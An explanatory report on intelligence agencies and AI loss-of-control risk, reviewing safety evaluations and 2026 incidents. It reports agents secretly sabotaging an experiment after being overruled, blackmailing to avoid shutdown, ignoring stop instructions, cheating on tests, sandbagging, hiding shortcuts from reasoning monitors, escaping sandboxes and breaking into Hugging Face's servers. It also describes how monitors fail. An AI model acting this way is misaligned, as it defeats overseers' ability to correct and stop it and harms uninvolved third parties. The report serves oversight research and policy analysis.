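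Such an early warning system could in principle detect an AI system acting on its own, since its developer would probably be the first to notice. But Bradshaw warned that AI attacks could exploit the outdated technology that governments and businesses still use, and she recommended AI as a defence. Her proposal also depends on the companies' willingness to talk. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, said on the same day that he opposed leaving the rules for AI to the companies or to "the superpowers".

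By October ASD was again publicly emphasising attackers. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that the agency called AI an "unprecedented" threat because state-backed and other hackers were using it to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale. ASD had issued more than 4,400 warnings in the previous year, an increase of 80%. The report's opening sentence describes foreign governments directing AI against computer networks, although its phrase "turn it loose" makes the AI sound uncontrolled.

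Mike Burgess, the director-general of Australia's ASIO, gave his annual threat assessment on 24 June 2026. *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026) reproduces the full speech, which mentions AI once, near the end, as one of the tools that ASIO is "aggressively adopting". The speech does not mention AI escaping human control, or terrorists or foreign spies using AI. Burgess described state hackers who had broken into the network of a critical infrastructure provider, mapped it and stolen the passwords of the people guarding it, but he did not mention AI in that account.

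The Director-General had many other threats to cover. In December 2025 gunmen had killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration on Bondi Beach, and much of the speech responds to the argument over whether ASIO had neglected terrorism. It also covers arson attacks directed by Iran, foreign governments pressing exiles to return home, and attempts to steal secrets about AUKUS, Australia's submarine and defence technology pact with Britain and the United States. The official notice, the National Intelligence Community's *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), summarises the threats as terrorism, sabotage, espionage and foreign interference.

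ASIO does see danger in AI. In April 2024, The Canberra Times' *Australian spies have used AI for many years* quoted Burgess as saying that AI would make foreign disinformation campaigns more prolific, credible and effective. That was a warning about misuse, but it shows how much ASIO's statements about AI can depend on the occasion. The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO’s Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) lists the groups Burgess had a message for in June. They included foreign spies, private investigators, journalists and potential recruits, but not AI companies, whose help Bradshaw would ask for in September.

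### Is Britain typical?

Services in these countries most often describe AI as a tool of their rivals. This description accounts for nearly all of the discussion of AI in Gabbard's remarks, ASD's annual report and Burgess's 2024 comments. It also fits the services' existing work, because when a hacker uses AI, an agency can still investigate who he is and whom he works for.

The Five Eyes cyber agencies describe AI agents as a weakness inside an organisation's own network, the only position that all five countries have formally endorsed together. They acknowledge that an agent can misbehave without an attacker and might even deceive people. The agencies ask companies to manage that possibility with permissions and logs, much as they would manage a careless contractor.

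McCallum went further than the others in presenting AI as a possible threat in itself. Only Gabbard's sentence comes close, and she may have meant enemy drones rather than runaway AI. Even if she did mean runaway AI, she mentioned it only once, whereas McCallum returned to the subject a year later with a new assessment centre. MI5 is therefore unusual in this group for the prominence it gives the idea.

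The gap may be smaller than it looks because of when the statements were made. Gabbard and Burgess had given their views, and the joint guidance had appeared, by the end of June 2026, before the more urgent British speeches of October and December. The fair comparison is with McCallum's first speech, which had 150 heavily hedged words on the risk to Gabbard's 35.

Gabbard and Burgess each explained their choice of subjects, though neither explanation was about AI. Gabbard told the senators that her assessment followed the order of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy, starting with threats to the homeland. Migration and drug cartels therefore came first, and AI came further down. Burgess said that ASIO's attention and resources "must go where the threat takes us", and in June 2026 that meant terrorism. He also said that when ASIO has concerns about a developing threat,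 "we inquire and investigate".

Differences in the agencies' jobs explain some of the pattern, since the organisations that defend networks have written most of the advice about AI agents. They don't explain why MI5 and ASIO, which have much the same job, treated AI so differently in their annual speeches. The recent mass murder that ASIO's Burgess had to address may be enough to explain the difference, but MI5's McCallum also had terrorism and Iranian plots to deal with and still discussed AI.

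The joint guidance doesn't show whether Britain is unusual more widely. Canada's cyber centre signed it, but the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which has the separate job of investigating spies and terrorists, did not. The Dutch, Nordic and Chinese services had no part in the guidance, so it isn't evidence of what they think or whether they are more or less worried than MI5.

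## What do tests show about AI systems and human oversight?

McCallum cited no experiments in his October 2025 warning, but researchers had already run some and have run many more since. Most of the results come from AISI, or from AI companies and their partners. They bear on three conditions that must all hold for an AI system to evade oversight: it has the necessary abilities, it tries, and nobody notices.

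The first two match the international survey's conditions of capability and tendency. Its other condition, opportunity, depends mostly on what people connect AI systems to, which laboratory tests cannot determine. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers part of this question by examining more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI agents use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly allowed agents to carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. AISI did not check that the interfaces worked as advertised, so the findings are evidence of what people were offering to AI agents, and only indirect evidence of what the agents were doing.

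### Could a system do it?

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers, like the runaway agent in the hospital example, would be much harder to switch off. AISI measures the skills this would take with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which covers four stages: getting the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), getting computing power, installing a copy, and keeping that copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI simulates these companies where possible.

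The December 2025 report gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Those figures measure success on simplified, separate tasks, so they don't mean that a 2025 model had a 60% chance of escaping. A real escape would require an agent to complete many steps in sequence without anyone detecting it. If there were only four steps and the agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The real chance was presumably lower, since 60% was an average and the models did worst at the last two stages, installing a copy and keeping it running. A real agent could retry a failed step, but each attempt would give somebody another chance to notice. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

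RepliBench was also designed to give reassurance more than warning. AISI explained when it introduced the test that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail at the whole job. A low score is therefore much more informative than a high one. As scores rise, the test gradually becomes unable to rule out autonomous replication, and a harder test is needed.

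The same report includes a broader measure of autonomy, which is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete without help. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 they did so over 40% of the time. In cybersecurity, the tasks that models could complete went from under ten minutes long in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling in length roughly every eight months.

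That pace has since increased. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling "every few months", and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. In the December 2025 report, models still struggled with realistic attacks that required them to succeed at several stages in a row, but a few months later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-stage attacks from start to finish.

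This matters for evasion because the late stages of self-replication, where the 2025 models were weakest, involve getting onto computers and staying there. A model that can carry out a whole network attack has at least some of those skills. But AISI describes its set of cyber tasks as narrow, and a simulated network is easier to attack than one with wary staff and unfamiliar equipment. The self-replication scores date from summer 2025. Models from late 2026 would very probably score higher, but confirming that would require running the replication tests on them.

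All of these measurements depend on the model doing its best. If a model strategically underperforms on a test, which researchers call "sandbagging", a developer could release a dangerous model without proper safeguards. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, including freely downloadable models several generations behind the best ones. It then looked for unrequested sandbagging by running an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no case of a model reasoning about deliberately doing badly, although in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently.

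The evidence shows only that AISI found no spontaneous sandbagging in models released up to autumn 2025. AISI acknowledged that its monitor might have missed some, and later experiments on what models leave out of their written reasoning help explain that caution.

### Would it try?

To test whether a model can do something, researchers can simply tell it to. Testing whether the model is inclined to do it is harder, because they have to give it a choice and make the behavior tempting without telling it what to do. The results depend heavily on how they do this.

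*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known experiments of this kind, from 2025, before describing new ones. In the 2025 experiments, researchers placed models from across the industry in fictional situations as autonomous agents. In one situation, a model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing a user. In others, it could commit corporate espionage or take actions that might lead to someone's death. Models from every major developer tested chose harmful actions at least some of the time.

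The 2025 write-up, parts of which appear in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), compares such a model to an "insider threat", a trusted employee who begins to work against the company. This is one of the few ideas in AI safety research that a security service would recognise immediately. The write-up attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, a stronger claim than the actions alone can support. According to the write-up, no such case was known outside experiments at the time.

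Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the original blackmail tests. However, a developer can easily improve a model's score on a well-known test without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. It is therefore more useful to know what models do in situations that nobody has prepared them for, which is roughly what the 2026 study examined.

In one of its scenarios, an AI agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company. The agent has objected to an experiment on the grounds that it would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent. The project lead has overruled the objection, and the experiment is due to start that night. The agent can carry on with the work, refuse, or interfere.

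Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, and in 11 of those it did so secretly, letting the team believe that the experiment had gone ahead as planned. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a total of 200 runs.

Across all 240 runs, the models interfered openly 88 times and secretly 12 times. Most of the models sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2. Whether the team is told matters for oversight, because a team that knows its agent has blocked an experiment can overrule or replace the agent, while a team that doesn't know may release a model believing that it has a property it lacks.

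These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers were looking for failures, and they adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might have done badly in versions the researchers didn't write. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the researchers' statistical method, 11 secret interventions in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, and none in 20 with a rate of up to about 16%. GPT-5.5, one of the 12 models tested, sorted all the transcripts into categories, including its own.

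The models may not have believed the story. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed doubt most often, writing in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it treats the story as fiction, and nobody can yet say which applied here.

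In another scenario, a fictional company founder asks an AI agent on his laptop to send investors a notice that understates what they are owed, and to hide the record of a payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 did most of what he asked and refused only when he asked for false board minutes. In another, it found the evidence of fraud, told a lawyer, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Many people would sympathise with the agent in the second run, but it ignored an instruction to stop from the person in charge of it, and human oversight is meant to prevent that. An agent that made the same decision on mistaken evidence would harm an innocent person.

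AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) is in some ways more informative, because nobody designed the tests to tempt the models. It reviews cyber tests in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a simulated network. The model is supposed to hack, but only within stated limits. AISI counted it as cheating when a model went beyond the task or broke the rules.

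All five models in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as minimums because the automated monitor that searched the records may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training strongly affect how often it cheats.

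In one case, a mistake in the researchers' setup made the test task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a later and worse incident, in which agents in another AISI cyber test took sustained action against real people.

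Most of this cheating looks like a determined effort to finish the task, not an attempt to escape supervision. AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming that a model meant to deceive anyone, and a model that has been told to hack may misjudge what it is allowed to do. But a model, like the coffee-fetching machine, can act against oversight without wanting freedom, for example by attacking its supervisors' computers because the answer might be there. Cheating also makes a model look more skilled than it is, the opposite of sandbagging. AISI therefore reads the records by hand, and says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

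### What training rewards

Some researchers have looked for the origin of such behaviour in how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers can't tell them apart by watching what they do.

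In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through its training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed those preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that required choosing between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

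With a version from earlier in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any invented documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. The 9% is more surprising. The model followed whatever it believed the grader valued, and when that was honesty, it nearly always kept its word, although its documents also said that OpenAI's own leadership cared more about finishing the task.

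A model like this might behave very well under supervision. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader, so such a model would have reason to satisfy it. The model might also score highly on safety tests for the same reason, which would make those tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The researchers worry about how it would behave when nobody is checking, or when the check is easy to fool, because its good behaviour was never tied to what its developers wanted.

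The experiment showed, at least for o3, that a preference for the grader can grow during ordinary training without anyone intending it. The trend towards following the grader appeared on some coding and honesty tasks and varied in strength between them. The o3 versions had not had any safety training, which a company would normally add before release, so the experiment doesn't show that the public has ever used a model like this. Breaking a promise to finish a piece of code is also very different from hiding from one's developers. A second experiment used an openly available OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, which other training had taught to cheat on tests. The average effect of its beliefs about the grader rose from 33 percentage points to 86.

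*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's newer model, by contrast, did not sabotage safety monitoring in company tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains that in tests of this type, researchers give a model a coding task in a real safety research project, where the work itself offers a chance to weaken a safeguard. They don't plant a weakness for it to find. A model that is only completing the task would have no reason to weaken the safeguard.

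Google may have fixed whatever made Gemini 3.1 Pro interfere in secret so often, but the two results come from different tests and can't confirm it. Lynch and colleagues gave the older model a grievance, an overruled objection and a deadline. A realistic coding task lacks those pressures, so it is a better guide to everyday work but weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it strongly objects to an instruction. Running both models through both tests would allow a direct comparison. Even a clean result on tests of this kind can't rule out that a model behaved well because it recognised the temptation as a test.

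### Would anyone notice?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. The most convenient way to supervise them is to have a person or another AI system read that reasoning for signs of trouble. This works only if the model writes down what matters, and an accident at Google showed how training can stop a model from doing so.

During a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, or ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

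The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Somebody who relied on reading the reasoning would have had no warning of these shortcuts.

The trend in suspicious remarks would have misled a supervisor even more than the silent cases. The remarks fell by more than half, so a supervisor who counted them might reasonably have reported that the model was improving, when its solutions suggested that it was getting worse. The penalty very probably caused the fall, because when Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the remarks there stayed at roughly the same level.

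This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. Developers can avoid the mistake now that they know about it, and Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The model need not have been trying to hide anything, since the training penalised certain words and those words became rarer. At the end of the run, it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. It is worrying, though, that this happened by accident, because an outside body such as AISI or MI5's new assessment centre could not tell from the reasoning alone whether a company had made the same mistake.

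Other experiments suggest that a model's reasoning can be incomplete even without such an accident. Højmark and colleagues studied two versions of o3. On one set of tests, these models discussed the grader in 30–32% of their records but acted to please it in 39–42%, so they must sometimes have done so without writing about it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

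These findings weaken one of the more reassuring results from 2025. AISI searched 2,700 test records for spontaneous sandbagging by looking for models that reasoned openly about doing badly. The search would have missed a model that underperformed without writing about it.

Another possibility is to ask the model directly. In the sabotage transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe at length, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted what it had done once the project lead asked it precise questions. The models AISI tested did not consistently acknowledge cheating when researchers asked about it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some of them may have thought the action was allowed. Direct questions take little effort and are worth asking, but a denial is weak evidence that a model did nothing wrong.

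AISI also tested deception probes, which are small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's written output became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both methods became less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task. Part of the difficulty is that capable models still make honest mistakes on hard tasks, and a monitor can't always distinguish these from deliberate failures.

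AISI's newest assessment, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), is more pessimistic about the trend. Based on its tests of models before their release, AISI wrote that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable "are weakening". It is now usual for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning, so reasoning that reveals less affects AI supervisors as well as human ones.

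A supervisor's ability to notice sabotage may also vary between models in ways that nobody checks in time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually able to control what appears in its written reasoning, and that the test that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model. The same model also interfered in secret most often in the 2026 sabotage scenario. There is no evidence that one caused the other, but a supervisor would want to know about both before giving the model sensitive work.

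### The international report's judgement

The 2026 edition of the international survey is the most recent attempt to weigh the evidence as a whole. More than 100 experts wrote it, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but that the relevant abilities were improving. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* also reports that systems had become better at operating autonomously and that the risk remained.

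The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that evaluations before release "do not always predict real-world behaviour" and that developers often keep important information to themselves, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Tests may therefore overstate the risk, since a model that sabotages a fictional experiment may never do so in an office, or understate it, since a model that behaves perfectly in a test may not do so afterwards.

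GPT-5.5's completed attack simulation, AISI's findings on cheating and the o3 experiment all came after the survey was published on 3 February 2026. If anything, they suggest that the survey understated how much abilities are improving. They don't overturn the judgement that systems could not yet cause a loss of control, because no model in these tests made itself impossible for its operators to stop.

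## Has an AI system already acted outside its developer's control?

Yes, AI agents have temporarily acted outside their developer's control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in with its own models, and staff then stopped the agents. Agents also reached systems they were not meant to reach in two smaller incidents at OpenAI that year and in two at organisations that test its models. People were able to end all of these incidents, so none was a loss of control as the two international reports use the term.

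### The Hugging Face break-in

Most of what the public knows about the July incident comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report the company published the same day, 26 August. The security firm CrowdStrike checked the main findings. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, investigated the models' behaviour independently and published their own account.

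The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest.

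The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and some began searching for answers outside the sandbox. Agents that should have worked alone began sharing what they found by leaving messages in an internal service meant for installing software. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. They also used flaws in the service to reach the internet.

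The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers, and they broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customer data.

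The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the right answer, but some had read online that the test also checked how an agent had found it, and they passed this on. OpenAI's version did not check this.

Some of the agents continued even though they had recognised that they might not be authorised to. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and carried on. A second stopped because it recognised that the task didn't cover real infrastructure, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part.

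### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software service and crashed it. Staff took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the following day agents had built a new message board and found another way onto the internet.

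Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to the break-in the next day, almost eight weeks after an agent had first reached the internet without permission. As in the hospital example, only the developer had the records that explained the break-in.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors were not running on these tests. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the run.

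Members of the US Congress asked OpenAI for a log of the hack, but the company's reply did not include one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called the refusal "deeply concerning". OpenAI's chronology also doesn't explain why staff thought on 27 June that the run could continue, which is perhaps the most important question for preventing a repeat. The company says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings.

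### Two pauses in training

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause applied only to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) made it sound broader. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards.

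OpenAI attributed this pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra, a model it had not yet released, rather than to a new escape. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. It confirmed this in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. At the Critical level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

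OpenAI did not give the dates of the August pause or specify what evidence would allow the largest run to begin. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* also describes a search of the wider AI safety literature for a standard that a developer must meet before it resumes work. The search found no figures and no solid framework. The usual wording is that risk must be "reduced to an acceptable level", which leaves the developer to decide what is acceptable.

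The second pause followed a real incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was doing a search task using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools.

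The main harm seems to have been to OpenAI, which resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) refers to "experimental models" and external "services", so the incident may have involved more than one agent and one chatbot. In the explanation that IANS quotes, OpenAI doesn't say who noticed the incident, how long the agent was online or what it sent to the chatbot.

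It admits that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that the kill switch had also failed. If so, that is more worrying than the gap in the network filter, because engineers expect such gaps and rely on being able to stop the system when they find one.

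### What OpenAI changed

The August reforms mainly changed how OpenAI detects worrying activity and decides what to do about it. The company extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

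Much of this depends on reading the models' written reasoning, which can be incomplete, as Google's training accident showed. According to Fortune, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to limit it.

After the September incident, OpenAI also changed its training environment. On 23 October it said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. It is better for OpenAI to find these flaws itself, but they suggest that the repairs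 made over the summer had not been enough.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings together the measures for training, use by OpenAI's staff and public release. Frontier training has no internet access, and the company's models continually test the containment. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). When staff order a research job to stop, a central system stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

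The 35-second halt might have mattered in September, if the kill switch did fail. It would have made little difference in July, because the delay came before anyone gave the order. Twenty-two days passed between the alert of 27 June and the one that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The automatic stop is more relevant to that failure, since it doesn't depend on a tired engineer judging at night whether a strange alert matters. Neither measure removes anything an agent has already left on other people's servers.

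Offline training also protects the public only until training ends. Customers want agents that can use the internet, so after release OpenAI has to rely on the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

### What OpenAI told MPs

On 13 October, the day McCallum announced MI5's new assessment centre, a committee of MPs questioned AI companies about safety. Constantin reports that, on rogue AI, OpenAI told the MPs "I cannot assure the committee" and said more incidents might come to light.

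The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held the hearing. Its witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), includes only one person from OpenAI, Tom Duff Gordon, who heads the company's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so the words are presumably his. He gave evidence alongside executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, after a panel that included former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns.

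The five words don't show exactly what assurance the MPs wanted. But if they were asking about other incidents, this was the only honest answer. OpenAI had reconstructed the May events only after investigating those of July, so it could hardly promise that its older records held nothing else. The public list of incidents is therefore a minimum.

The committee's own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), suggests the same. Its summary says that AI agents have "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards", but doesn't name the government systems. It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. The Commons science committee had also been asking questions since September. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what the government had concluded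 from the Hugging Face incident and whether the reporting requirements were adequate.

### Faulty set-ups and disobeyed instructions

Three other cases from 2026 differ in how much of the blame belongs to the people who set up the task.

The clearest example of a faulty set-up comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) describes how Irregular gave models a fictional target to attack and told them they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access anyway, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. This closely resembles the example of the security company's mistyped address. The site's owner suffered a real attack, but the model was doing what its instructions described. Irregular has also reported related incidents involving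 other developers' models in the same environment.

In another case, an OpenAI model disobeyed an explicit instruction. The company was using the new model internally on long tasks, including a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Staff had told it to report its results only in Slack, the company's internal chat service. After finding an improvement, the model spent about an hour working out how to get past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on the public site GitHub, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

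The model had a partial excuse, since the contest's public rules told entrants to post their results on GitHub. But the people it was working for had given it a more specific instruction, and it got around a barrier to follow the general one. The direct harm was slight. In July, OpenAI wrote in an account of its experience with long-running models that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to get around it. The company paused internal use of the model and restored access some weeks later, after rebuilding the safeguards.

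The third case, at the AI Security Institute (AISI), is harder to classify. On 25 July AISI began a test in which agents had to attack three simulated networks. It gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack and listed several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet.

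AISI later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. Seventeen involved a model or models from another developer, which OpenAI does not name, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, OpenAI says, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that the other developer's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside companies. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, but the setup didn't work. The test is probably the one in which AISI says agents took sustained action against real people.

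AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI considered the actions unsanctioned, but acknowledged that its incomplete instructions may have contributed to them. Both the set-up and the agents seem to be at fault. A human security tester with the same instructions would probably have known not to use a stranger's login, although a written contract usually settles such questions before human testers start.

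### Was any of this a loss of control?

None of the cases meets the definitions in the two international reports, because people regained control every time. In July OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the research model's weights, and in September it stopped the training run. AISI and Irregular ended their tests too.

The Hugging Face incident comes closest. It clearly meets the looser definition, since OpenAI could not reliably predict or steer the agents. On the scale from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control, it could reasonably be called "bounded" if the theft of credentials and private code from one company counts as severe harm. It would not qualify if severe harm is limited to events such as deaths or failed power grids. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of the "possibility of loss-of-control incidents", which stops short of calling this incident one.

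The more practical test is whether people could still monitor, correct and stop the system, and the results were mixed. The agents' messages and reasoning were readable, so monitoring failed mostly because nobody was reading them. The failure of correction was more troubling, because staff cleared the message board and closed the route to the internet, but agents had replaced both within three days. Staff could still stop the system by ending the runs, and OpenAI's summary doesn't describe any agent resisting.

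The GitHub case, the September escape and the two events at AISI involving GPT-5.6 Sol were deviations. The harm was slight, and people could interrupt the agents. The GitHub case is still important evidence about whether models will act against their overseers, because the model disobeyed a clear instruction and got past a barrier. Irregular's case was an accident and is much weaker evidence of this. The August pause was OpenAI's response to earlier events and to what Astra might be able to do, not an incident itself.

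Some of the July evidence is also a weaker guide to ordinary use than it looks. OpenAI had told the models to hack and had removed safeguards. In later tests, it found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But developers will keep testing models without safeguards because they need to know what the models can do, and the events in July showed that such a test can harm a company not involved in it.

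The answer would be different if the agents had used their access to OpenAI's research cluster to start a copy of the model on servers elsewhere, as the runaway agent does in the hospital example. OpenAI's summary describes no attempt to do this.

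## How can an agency assess a threat with no human adversary?

An agency can estimate how dangerous an AI system is without knowing whether it has goals or what they are. The agency needs evidence of how the system behaves, most of which AI companies hold, and a way to turn that evidence into a probability. Britain's intelligence and security services have a method for making such estimates about people, but only parts of it work for software.

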